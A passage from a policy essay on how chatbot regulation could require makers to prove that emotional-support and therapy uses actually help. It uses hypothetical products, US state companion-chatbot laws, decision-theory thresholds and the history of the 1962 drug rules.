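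Satchel, an invented chatbot, shows how they differ. Its maker sells it for email, recipes and homework, and a line under the chat window reads "Satchel is not therapy". But Satchel has stored the fact that one user feels low on Sunday evenings. When she types that she is dreading work, it suggests that she write down the thought and list the evidence against it, a standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy. Satchel has five million adult users in the United States. According to Pew, about half of American adults use chatbots and a tenth of all adults use them for emotional support. If Satchel's users are typical, about a million of them sometimes use a chatbot for support.

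| Trigger | Does it cover Satchel? | How the maker could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | No | Keep the disclaimer |
| Design features | Yes, if the rule lists memory of moods or therapy exercises | Change the features |
| Foreseeable use | Yes | Block conversations about feelings |
| Known use | Yes, once the maker has measured it | Avoid measuring it |
| Number of users | Yes, above a threshold such as one million | Stay small or split the product |

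A rule can treat the maker's intentions as a claim, as well as its advertising. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) describes the GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, as covering chatbots designed or marketed to simulate an emotional relationship. Satchel's maker could answer that the memory only saves people from repeating themselves, and a regulator might need internal documents to show otherwise. Bills in Pennsylvania and Louisiana instead cover chatbots that talk like a therapist and lead users to reasonably believe they are getting mental health treatment. Satchel's disclaimer would count against that belief, but a user who has done the exercises for three months might still reasonably hold it.

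Design features are easier to check, because a regulator can test the product. New York's companion law, passed in 2025, covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. Satchel remembers conversations and sustains personal dialogue, so the law probably covers it if it greets the user on Sunday by asking how she feels, but probably not if it waits for her to raise the subject, even though the rest of the conversation may be identical. Companies can design products to avoid the law, much as they can word a label to stay in the wellness category.

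Foreseeable use is a harder trigger to escape. After so many surveys, any maker of a popular chatbot can foresee that people will confide in it. But this trigger covers every general-purpose chatbot from the day it launches, even one with 300 users. It would also give a cautious company a reason to make its chatbot refuse any conversation about sadness.

Basing the burden of proof on known use is fairer to makers, because the use is actually happening. OpenAI's estimates of distress among ChatGPT users show that a large company can measure it. But OpenAI did not have to publish those estimates, and a rule that imposed a burden of proof on companies that knew of a use would discourage the next company from making them. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring every large company to measure the main uses of its chatbot by the same method.

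The simplest trigger for a duty to provide evidence is the number of users. Gluck and Fryc found user thresholds in Utah and Nebraska bills from early 2026, which combined a threshold of one million monthly users with human-like responses and likely access by minors. A threshold exempts small firms that cannot afford trials. But on its own it does not specify what a company should study, and it misses a companion app whose 200,000 users talk to it for hours.

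Combining the last two triggers would deal with some of these problems. A rule could require any company with more than a million users to estimate each year how many of them use its chatbot for emotional support and for schoolwork, and to test the effects of either use if it involves more than, say, 100,000 people. Satchel would have to run tests based on its emotional support use alone. Smaller apps that advertise a benefit would still have to prove it under the claims rule. Neither rule would cover a small companion app that advertises no benefit, which is a reason to keep some rule about design features too.

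### What the state laws do to the burden

American states have been quick to regulate chatbots, but almost none of their laws address whether a chatbot helps anyone. The table compares five laws passed in 2025.

| State law | Effect on the burden of proof | Would it cover Satchel? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | No evidence is enough: AI may not provide therapy | Probably not, if Satchel offers only self-help |
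| Nevada | A company may not say its AI can provide professional mental health care, even if a trial supports the claim | Probably not |
| Utah | A company can earn a legal defence by documenting safety tests | Only if a reasonable person would take it for therapy |
| California | Adds safety duties but no duty to prove benefit | Probably |
| New York | The same | Only if it asks unprompted questions about emotions |

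Illinois goes furthest, reserving therapy for licensed professionals, who may use AI for some supporting tasks. A company could not offer a chatbot to the public there as therapy even if a large independent trial found that it relieved depression as well as a therapist did. The law therefore removes the reward for proving a benefit along with the risk of false claims. It exempts self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy, so a disclaimer can matter in Illinois too. Slingshot AI blocked Ash in the state, but people there can still discuss the same problems with ChatGPT.

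Nevada's law also bars systems specifically programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. Satchel's maker can reply that it programmed a general assistant. The company with the specialised product therefore faces the stricter rule in both states, as it does under federal device law.

Utah comes closest to rewarding evidence. Its law covers chatbots that the supplier presents as able to provide therapy, or that a reasonable person would believe can provide it. A supplier accused of practising without a licence can defend itself if it has filed a policy with the state and followed it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists took part in development and how the supplier tests, before release and regularly afterwards, that the chatbot is no riskier than therapy with a licensed professional. The supplier must prove this defence. But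 because the testing is about risk, a harmless chatbot could pass even if it didn't help its users.

California's law defines companion chatbots by their ability to simulate a social relationship, regardless of how the company markets them. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists the main duties, which took effect in January 2026. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is not human, have a protocol for mental health crises and give minors extra protection, such as regular reminders to take a break. New York's 2025 law also requires disclosure and a crisis protocol.

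### The laws of 2026

Other states have mostly copied the companion laws. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve such laws by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to help, usually as a condition of offering the chatbot in the state. This resembles a premarket requirement, but companies generally don't have to show that the protocol works.

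A few provisions come closer to requiring evidence. Oregon tells companies to use "clinical best practices and expertise" when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has referred them to a crisis service. Hawaii requires evidence-based methods for measuring such thoughts. In Colorado, draft rules published in August and open for comment until late October would let the attorney general consider how well a company had tested, monitored and documented its safeguards for minors. If the final rules keep this approach, a company with no test results will find it harder to argue that its measures were reasonable.

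Tobey and colleagues also found at least eight laws that deal only with mental health chatbots, first in Nevada, Utah and Illinois and later in Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. Most of these laws concern products designed for mental health or described that way, so a product may still fall outside them if its maker disclaims that purpose.

Connecticut has adopted something like a foreseeability trigger. From 2027, a company may not offer a companion chatbot to minors there if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. These include offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. The definition of a companion chatbot covers any chatbot that simulates human conversation, apart from exempt business and other narrow uses. Satchel's thought exercise could well count as a mental health service, so its maker might have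 to remove the exercise for teenagers or keep them out. Capability is an even broader test than foreseeable use, because a chatbot may be capable of something its users never ask for.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced in January, goes further on design by listing features that a company may not offer to minors. One is the use of information about a user's mental health that the chatbot learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Satchel's memory of Sunday evenings would break that rule. The original bill also forbids a chatbot to call itself "I" or to act as a coach or counsellor, and it has no exception for tutors. A chatbot tutor could not use its memory of a pupil's panic over fractions the day before, even if a trial showed that doing so helped the pupil learn.

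Under the bill as introduced, if someone harms themselves after a chatbot encouraged them to, the court would also presume that the chatbot caused or contributed to the injury, and the company would have to prove otherwise. This would remove one of the largest obstacles for plaintiffs in the current lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that the legislature passed a version of the measure in early June and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul.

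Whether all these laws cover the most popular chatbots depends on their definitions. Eichen explains in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* that the laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska apply to any publicly available service that primarily simulates human conversation. But MultiState notes in *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) that most enacted laws exempt systems whose main purpose is not companionship, including productivity tools and virtual assistants. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is mainly for information and work, and Pew's figures would support it. Accepting that argument would leave the 10% of adults who seek emotional support from chatbots with less protection because other uses are more common.

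Companies have tried to influence the definitions. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are seeking rules that exempt some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes a group of similar bills with an exception for web applications that could cover popular Meta and Google chatbots. Only the attorney general could enforce some of the bills, so an injured user could not sue under them.

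### Federal attempts to override the states

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws in December 2025, a week before New York adopted its law on advanced models. An executive order cannot repeal a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Six months later the states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026).

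In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override some state laws for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the bill as covering laws "targeting the development of AI models". The companion laws mostly regulate whoever offers a chatbot to the public, so many of them might stay in force. A duty to test a model before release would be more likely to be overridden, because a company could argue that it regulates development.

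Days later, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* that the administration was negotiating a broader bargain, in which Congress would block state AI laws and in return pass federal measures, including the Kids Online Safety Act and age verification. Congress was still considering several chatbot proposals in September. If it overrode the states without adopting a duty of its own, most of the safety rules described here would no longer apply to general-purpose chatbots. The rules on evidence of benefit would hardly change, since the states have written so few.

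### Whether makers can prove every use

Makers of general-purpose products object that nobody could prove the benefits of every use. A company that sells notebooks does not have to show that keeping a diary relieves depression. People use chatbots to plan weddings, write code and argue about football, and a separate trial for each use would be absurd. The makers are right about rare uses and about uses whose results people can judge for themselves, such as planning a holiday.

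But a few uses account for a large share of the activity, and Pew listed the main ones in nine lines. Emotional support and schoolwork deserve attention because the user often cannot tell whether the chatbot helped. The comparison to a notebook is also weaker when a product replies to the user, since a notebook does not remember last Sunday or choose an exercise.

A maker can study these uses partly from data it already holds. Satchel's maker could invite users who discuss their moods to join a study, switch off the mood memory for a random half, and send everyone the PHQ-9 at the start and after eight weeks. To detect an effect size of 0.1, it would need about 3,100 people to finish the study, the same number Lantern's maker would need to compare Lantern with a workbook. If three in ten dropped out, it would need to recruit about 4,500, fewer than one in 200 of the million who seek support.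 An outside company would struggle to run this experiment because it can't switch off Satchel's memory.

The experiment would show whether the memory helps, but not whether Satchel as a whole does. To test that, the company would need a comparison group that did not use Satchel for support, and people in that group could open another chatbot instead. Researchers could still compare Satchel with a specific alternative, such as a workbook, and check how many people in each group used a rival chatbot.

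Privacy is a harder problem. To find users who discuss their moods, the company has to classify conversations that many of those users have kept from everyone they know. The American Psychological Association worries about companies building profiles from such disclosures. An anonymous survey of a random sample of users would reveal less about individuals and still give a good enough estimate of how many seek support. Only users who then volunteered for a trial would need to share their scores.

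### Evidence that would decide between the triggers

The case for requiring proof only when a company claims a benefit depends partly on whether disclaimers change what people do. A company could show "not therapy" to a random half of users who raise emotional problems and ask everyone three months later whether they had contacted a professional. With about 7,700 people in total, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 10% to 12%. Such an increase would mean the disclaimer gave users some protection. There would be little reason to let a disclaimer release a company from its duty if people ignored it.

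Design features can be tested by switching them on or off and checking whether the outcome changes. In the Turkish tutoring experiment, withholding answers prevented the harm, which supports a rule for chatbots that give pupils finished homework. There is no equally clear result yet for emotional support. If memory and unprompted questions turned out to make no difference there, laws based on those features would regulate the wrong thing, and known use would be the better trigger.

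A survey of which chatbots people use for support could help settle the threshold for the number of users. If three or four products account for nearly all of this use, a high threshold would cover most users and spare small firms. If many people use obscure companion apps, a high threshold would miss them.

The new state laws will also allow a comparison, because they take effect at different times. According to WashU Law, those in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027 and those in Idaho and Nebraska on 1 July. Researchers could follow chatbot users in all four states, and in states without such laws, and compare how often they seek professional help before and after each date. Suicide is too rare for data from so few states to show reliably whether the laws affect it. The companies' product changes may be easier to observe. If chatbots stop asking unprompted questions in the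 states that define companions by such questions, but people confide in them as much as before, the definition will have affected only their design.

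## Which mistakes cost more, and who can prove most cheaply

A duty to produce evidence leaves open what should happen while people wait for it. A regulator or school that decides early may release a product that is useless or harmful, or withhold one that works. Releasing a bad product is the more visible mistake because journalists and politicians can name the victims, while people who would have recovered with a withheld chatbot do not know what they missed. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) quotes an FDA commissioner who could find no congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug, although hearings that criticised approvals were so frequent that the FDA had not tried to count them.

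### When to release a product without proof

Let p be the chance that a product works, B the gain if it does and H the loss if it does not. H includes wasted money, direct harm and any better care that users give up. Withholding the product gains and loses nothing, so release is better on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Adding p × H to both sides and dividing by B + H gives the release rule:

p > H ÷ (B + H)

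The table applies the rule to four cases, using invented dollar values per user.

| Product and user | B | H | Release if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flashcards, for a pupil who would otherwise reread notes | $50 | $10 | 17% |
| Homework chatbot that hands over answers | $50 | $100 | 67% |
| Therapy chatbot for severe depression, for a patient who might drop a psychiatrist | $1,000 | $4,000 | 80% |
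| The same chatbot, for a patient with no other care | $1,000 | $500 | 33% |

A school can reasonably try the flashcards on a hunch. The homework chatbot needs more evidence because pupils may learn less with it than with a textbook, as pupils in Turkey did with GPT Base.

Much of the dispute over AI therapy is about which of the last two rows is typical. Diana Zuckerman and Public Citizen worry about patients who lose effective treatment, while the telemedicine lobby ATA Action is thinking of patients who would otherwise wait months or get nothing. A chatbot that anyone can download reaches both kinds of patient. If half its users have a psychiatrist, the average loss is $2,250 and the threshold is 69%. The $500 loss would also be far too low an estimate for a chatbot that responds badly to suicidal users, even if they have no other care.

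Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) derives a similar rule for licences and other decisions about what people may do in future, and compares these to medical decisions. A doctor may suggest a cheap, safe vitamin that will probably do nothing, but should be almost certain before ordering a dangerous cancer treatment. The civil courts' usual standard, "more likely than not", sets the threshold at 50% whatever the stakes. In the release rule, that threshold is correct only if B and H are equal.

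Kaplow also argues that decisions about future conduct should consider base rates, in this case how often similar products work. The pooled chatbot trials imply that the true effect would be above zero in roughly seven of ten new settings. That rate is high enough to justify releasing a chatbot to mildly depressed people who have no other help, if the 33% threshold is about right for them. It falls short of the 80% threshold, and most of the large trials excluded people at high risk. Some of the positive effects would be too small to matter.

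The release rule can also help decide whether to require one trial or two. If one in ten chatbots works, a chatbot that passes one trial still falls just short of the 80% threshold and needs a second. If half of chatbots work, one trial is enough. People who agree about the stakes can therefore disagree about the number of trials if they assume different base rates.

### What a trial is worth

A regulator can also wait for a trial before deciding. Suppose the hypothetical chatbot Lantern has a 50% chance of working and will stay in use for five years. It is worth $10 million a year to the public if it works and costs the public $6 million a year if it does not, so the threshold for approving it is a 37.5% chance that it works. Lantern would pass a trial with 80% probability if it works and 2.5% if it does not.

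Untested use gains an average of $2 million a year (half of $10 million minus half of $6 million). After a trial, the gain rises to about $3.9 million a year, because the regulator can usually stop a useless product. The table leaves out the cost of the trial.

| Policy | Average gain over five years |
|---|---|
| Never release Lantern | $0 |
| Release it to everyone and never test it | $10.0m |
| Test it for a year, then release it if it passes | $15.7m |
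| Release it to a tenth of users during the trial year, then to everyone if it passes | $15.9m |
| Release it to everyone, and withdraw it after one year if it fails | $17.7m |
| Release it to everyone, and withdraw it after three years if it fails | $13.9m |

Even though Lantern clears the threshold for release without proof, testing it first is worth up to $5.7 million more than never testing it. Releasing it to everyone during the trial looks best only if the trial finishes on time and a useless product comes off the market at once, but Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, stayed on sale for four years after its failed trial. If full release would delay Lantern's withdrawal beyond about two years, limited release is better.

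Limited release can also make sense for a riskier product. Suppose Lantern were for severe depression and would cost the public $40 million a year if it did not work. Full release without a test would lose $75 million over five years. Releasing it to a tenth of users during the trial would lose $1.5 million that year and gain $14 million over the next four, which is better than either full release or permanent refusal. An ordinary trial before release would avoid the $1.5 million loss, so limited release is better only if nobody would otherwise pay for the trial or if it produces an answer sooner.

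### Companies that gamble on a trial

So far, p has been a fixed number. But companies choose which products to submit, and the standard of proof affects their choice. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, models approval as a contest between a regulator and a company that knows more about its product. If a trial costs C, approval earns the company R and a useless product passes with probability a, the maker of a useless product profits on average from applying when

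a × R > C

The regulator can deter such makers by keeping a below C ÷ R. Tetenov calculates that this ratio is about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually precedes a drug's approval. On this argument alone, drug regulators could be much less strict than they are now.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows how the size of the reward affects whether the maker of a useless drug applies for approval. In its example, a trial costs $10 million and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval earns $100 million, the maker of a useless drug would lose an average of $5 million by applying, so it doesn't apply. If approval earns $1 billion, the maker would gain an average of $40 million. If useless drugs then outnumber effective ones by 20 to 1 and effective ones pass 80% of the time, about 56% of approved drugs are useless.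 Cutting the pass rate for useless drugs to 0.5% would make applying unprofitable for their makers again.

Bates and colleagues also assess three simplified versions of FDA practice, assuming $50 million in trial costs. Under a two-trial standard, a useless drug has a 1 in 1,600 chance of approval, so applying is profitable only if approval is worth more than $80 billion. With one trial at a stricter threshold, the break-even point is $10 billion. If success in either of two trials is enough, it falls to about $1 billion. That last standard is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

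Software trials are much cheaper, which makes gambling more attractive. Suppose a chatbot trial costs $200,000 and FDA authorisation would bring in $20 million in extra profit. If useless chatbots pass at the usual rate of 2.5%, the maker of one can expect $500,000 on average from a $200,000 trial. The FDA would have to set the rate below 1% to deter that maker. A rate of 0.5% would cut the expected reward to $100,000, and Lantern's trial would need about 520 people instead of 350. Requiring two trials at the usual rate would cut the reward to $12,500. A low trial cost is therefore a reason for a stricter standard, and it makes that standard easier for honest companies to meet.

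This argument depends on authorisation being valuable. If a company can sell the same chatbot as a wellness product without authorisation, then authorisation is worth only the extra profit it brings, for example from insurers' payments. If that profit is less than the cost of a trial, a strict standard will not keep a useless chatbot off the market, because its maker will skip the trial and sell it as a wellness product.

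Bates and colleagues also acknowledge that companies rarely know for certain that a product is useless, and that lawsuits, damage to their reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for weakly proven drugs may discourage them from gambling. These checks are probably weaker for a free or inexpensive app that people choose themselves.

Measuring more outcomes raises a similar problem within a single trial. A chatbot company can add questionnaires on anxiety, sleep and loneliness for almost nothing. Ten independent outcomes give a useless chatbot a 22% chance of at least one lucky result, just as ten separate studies would. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus conclude in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that the less extra tests add to the cost of research, the more regulators should correct for them. If they add nothing, it is appropriate to divide the 2.5% threshold by the number of tests,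 which gives 0.25% for each of the ten outcomes.

### Disease severity and staged approval

Other researchers set the standard of proof by weighing the two mistakes for each disease. According to Bates and colleagues, a 2019 analysis by Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat led them to call for test thresholds from 1% to 30%, depending on the class of drug. Bates and colleagues use values from that analysis in their own example, where the gain from an effective drug for a severe disease is ten times the loss from a useless one. For a milder disease, the gain is only four-sevenths of the loss. Under the release rule, these ratios give thresholds of 9% for the severe disease and 64% for the milder one.

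Severe illness therefore lowers the threshold there, whereas severe depression raised it to 80% in the table of four cases. The thresholds differ because a patient with an untreatable cancer gives up little by trying an unproven drug, while a patient with severe depression may give up medication or therapy that works. A regulator should therefore consider what treatment patients would lose, as well as how ill they are.

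Bates and colleagues warn that the 2019 analysis does not consider how companies would respond to looser standards. If useless drugs had a 30% chance of passing, a $50 million trial of one would be profitable on average once approval was worth more than about $167 million. Companies would then have good reason to test many of the drugs they now abandon.

Staged approval can give patients early access without rewarding this gamble. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) design rewards that grow as evidence accumulates, measured by a score that is hard to inflate by checking the results repeatedly. A useless product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20, and at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. The regulator sets the reward for each score so that the maker of a useless product cannot expect to recover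 its costs.

Lantern's maker, for example, might spend $200,000 on a trial. At a score of 20, the regulator lets the maker sell Lantern to a limited group of patients, which is worth $2 million. At 200, it allows general sale, worth another $20 million. If Lantern is useless, each reward is worth at most $100,000 on average ($2 million ÷ 20 and $20 million ÷ 200), so the maker can at best expect to break even. If Lantern works, patients get it before the trial is over. TEMPO also allows limited release, but its published terms do not tie wider access to levels of evidence in this way.

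### Who can find out most cheaply

A regulator that wants evidence still has to decide who should produce it. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treat the burden of proof as a way for courts to save money on evidence. In their model, whoever bears the burden presents evidence only when it is favourable, and the other side presents nothing. Applied to AI products, the rule would give the burden to the maker when

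p × maker's cost < (1 − p) × critics' cost

Suppose a trial of Lantern would cost its maker $200,000 and critics $1 million, because critics have to recruit users from scratch and cannot switch features on or off. Suppose also that each side would run a trial only if the result would support its case. If Lantern has a 50% chance of working, the expected cost is $100,000 with the burden on the maker and $500,000 with the burden on critics. Critics should bear the burden only if Lantern is more than 83% likely to work.

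Hay and Spier assume that both sides already know what the evidence will show. Nobody knows that about an untested chatbot, so whoever bears the burden has to pay for a trial to find out. The probability that the claim is true then matters less, and the difference between the two sides' costs of proof matters more, which strengthens the case for putting the burden on the maker.

Courts often consider access to evidence when deciding who has to prove a claim. In the US Tax Court, taxpayers generally have to prove that the government's assessment is wrong, because they know more about their own finances. If goods are damaged in someone else's care, courts presume that this person was careless. AI companies similarly hold the conversation logs and control which version each user gets.

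A court can also draw conclusions from a company's silence. If the company could easily present a favourable result and does not, the result is probably unfavourable. But this inference works only if the company has run the study. If courts hold silence against only those companies that have completed a study, the safest choice is never to run one. A clear duty to test removes the advantage of not testing.

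Hay and Spier also distinguish the burden of proof from the standard of proof, so a legislature could require the makers of flashcard apps to produce evidence of benefit but accept a small classroom trial as sufficient.

The default matters for a chatbot because the company decides whether the evidence will exist, and a company whose product is already on sale has less reason to produce it. Kaplow treats the default as immaterial in his analysis of licences, but in his model a tribunal sees the evidence and makes a decision under either default.

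Others can sometimes test a product more cheaply than its maker can. Schools already hold exam results, so a group of districts may be able to test an AI tutor for less. If dozens of apps use the same breathing exercise, one public trial of the exercise costs less than dozens of private ones. The maker's evidence may also be less credible, as Wolf and colleagues' comparison of education studies suggests. The maker could reasonably provide access and money while independent researchers run the trial.

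### What the 1962 drug rules cost

The best-known attempt to measure the cost of requiring proof first is by the economist Sam Peltzman. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, concluded that the 1962 rules harmed patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. Seidman summarises the annual figures, in the dollars of the time:

- about $100 million saved on ineffective drugs
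- $300 million to $400 million lost because fewer new drugs and less information reached patients
- about $50 million lost because drug companies faced less competition

According to Reason (1973), a libertarian magazine sympathetic to his work, Peltzman also estimated that delaying a major drug such as streptomycin, which treats tuberculosis, would cost about $1 billion. He valued preventing a typical drug disaster at about $100 million, and thought such a delay was at least as likely as a disaster.

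The number of new drugs fell. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas count 233 new chemical entities (drugs with a new active substance) in the United States from 1957 to 1961 and 93 in the next five years. The FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. Grabowski and colleagues found little support for the second claim, because most academic lists of important new drugs also showed a decline.

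They objected that Peltzman had blamed the 1962 rules for the whole gap between the number of new drugs he predicted and the actual number. Scientists may also have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious. To separate these causes, the team compared the United States with Britain, which did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The team estimated that the rules had multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3. That was more than a third of the total increase, so the rules had a large effect, though smaller than Peltzman claimed.

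William Wardell, a pharmacologist, also compared the two countries and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by being more cautious. Peltzman wanted Congress to repeal the 1962 rules, but Wardell preferred to keep a regulator and rely more on monitoring drugs after release.

Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is harder to apply to AI therapy than his estimate of the costs. He reasoned that if companies had been misleading doctors, demand for new drugs would have dropped as doctors learned the truth. He found little sign of a drop before 1962, so he concluded that little money had been wasted. But Seidman points out that doctors generally learn little from experience without large controlled experiments. The problem is even bigger with depression, because a useless chatbot can keep its customers if many of them recover anyway.

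Later research suggests that regulators can reduce delay without accepting weaker evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* examines laws under which drug companies pay fees to fund faster reviews, and estimates that these laws raised consumer welfare by $5 billion to $19 billion. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan finds that the faster approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". But speed was exceptionally valuable in a pandemic, and a chatbot trial would cause much less delay than drug development does.

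### When an update needs new proof

Each update weakens the evidence from earlier trials. Suppose one successful trial has raised the chance that Lantern works from 50% to 97%, and each later update has a 5% chance of destroying the benefit. After four updates, the chance that it works is about 79%, just below the 80% threshold for severe depression. It would stay above the 37.5% threshold for everyday stress for 18 updates. With monthly updates, the same software would therefore need new proof about every four months for severe depression and about every year and a half for everyday stress.

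The size of the check should depend on what the update could change.

| Update | Reasonable check |
|---|---|
| New colours, or a corrected crisis-line number | A record of the change |
| Revised instructions about tone or safety | A fixed set of test conversations, including crises |
| New underlying model, same exercises and users | The test conversations, then a randomised comparison of the old and new versions |
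| New kind of therapy, a memory of users' moods, or new patients such as teenagers | A new trial against an outside comparison, such as a workbook |

A popular app has enough users to compare two versions, but a small firm might not. The firm could keep the tested version for longer or share the cost of testing with other firms that use the same model.

These comparisons could miss a series of small losses. If an 800-person comparison is designed to rule out a loss of 0.2 standard deviations, an update that reduces the benefit by 0.05 would pass more than half the time, and six such updates would eliminate an effect of 0.30. A maker should therefore also repeat the comparison with a workbook or a waitlist occasionally. It could do this cheaply by having a small, randomly chosen group of new users start a few weeks later.

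Many companies rent their model from a supplier that may change or retire it. A contract could require the supplier to give notice and keep the old version running long enough for a comparison. Unannounced changes are harder to deal with. Chugg and colleagues cite work by Velasevic and others on contracts that protect users from a provider that secretly switches to a weaker model. The contracts rely on tests that remain valid however often someone checks the results. A therapy company could use such tests to check its supplier's model every day, but they would detect only a change in the model. The company would still have to compare patients' outcomes to find out whether the change had made them worse off.
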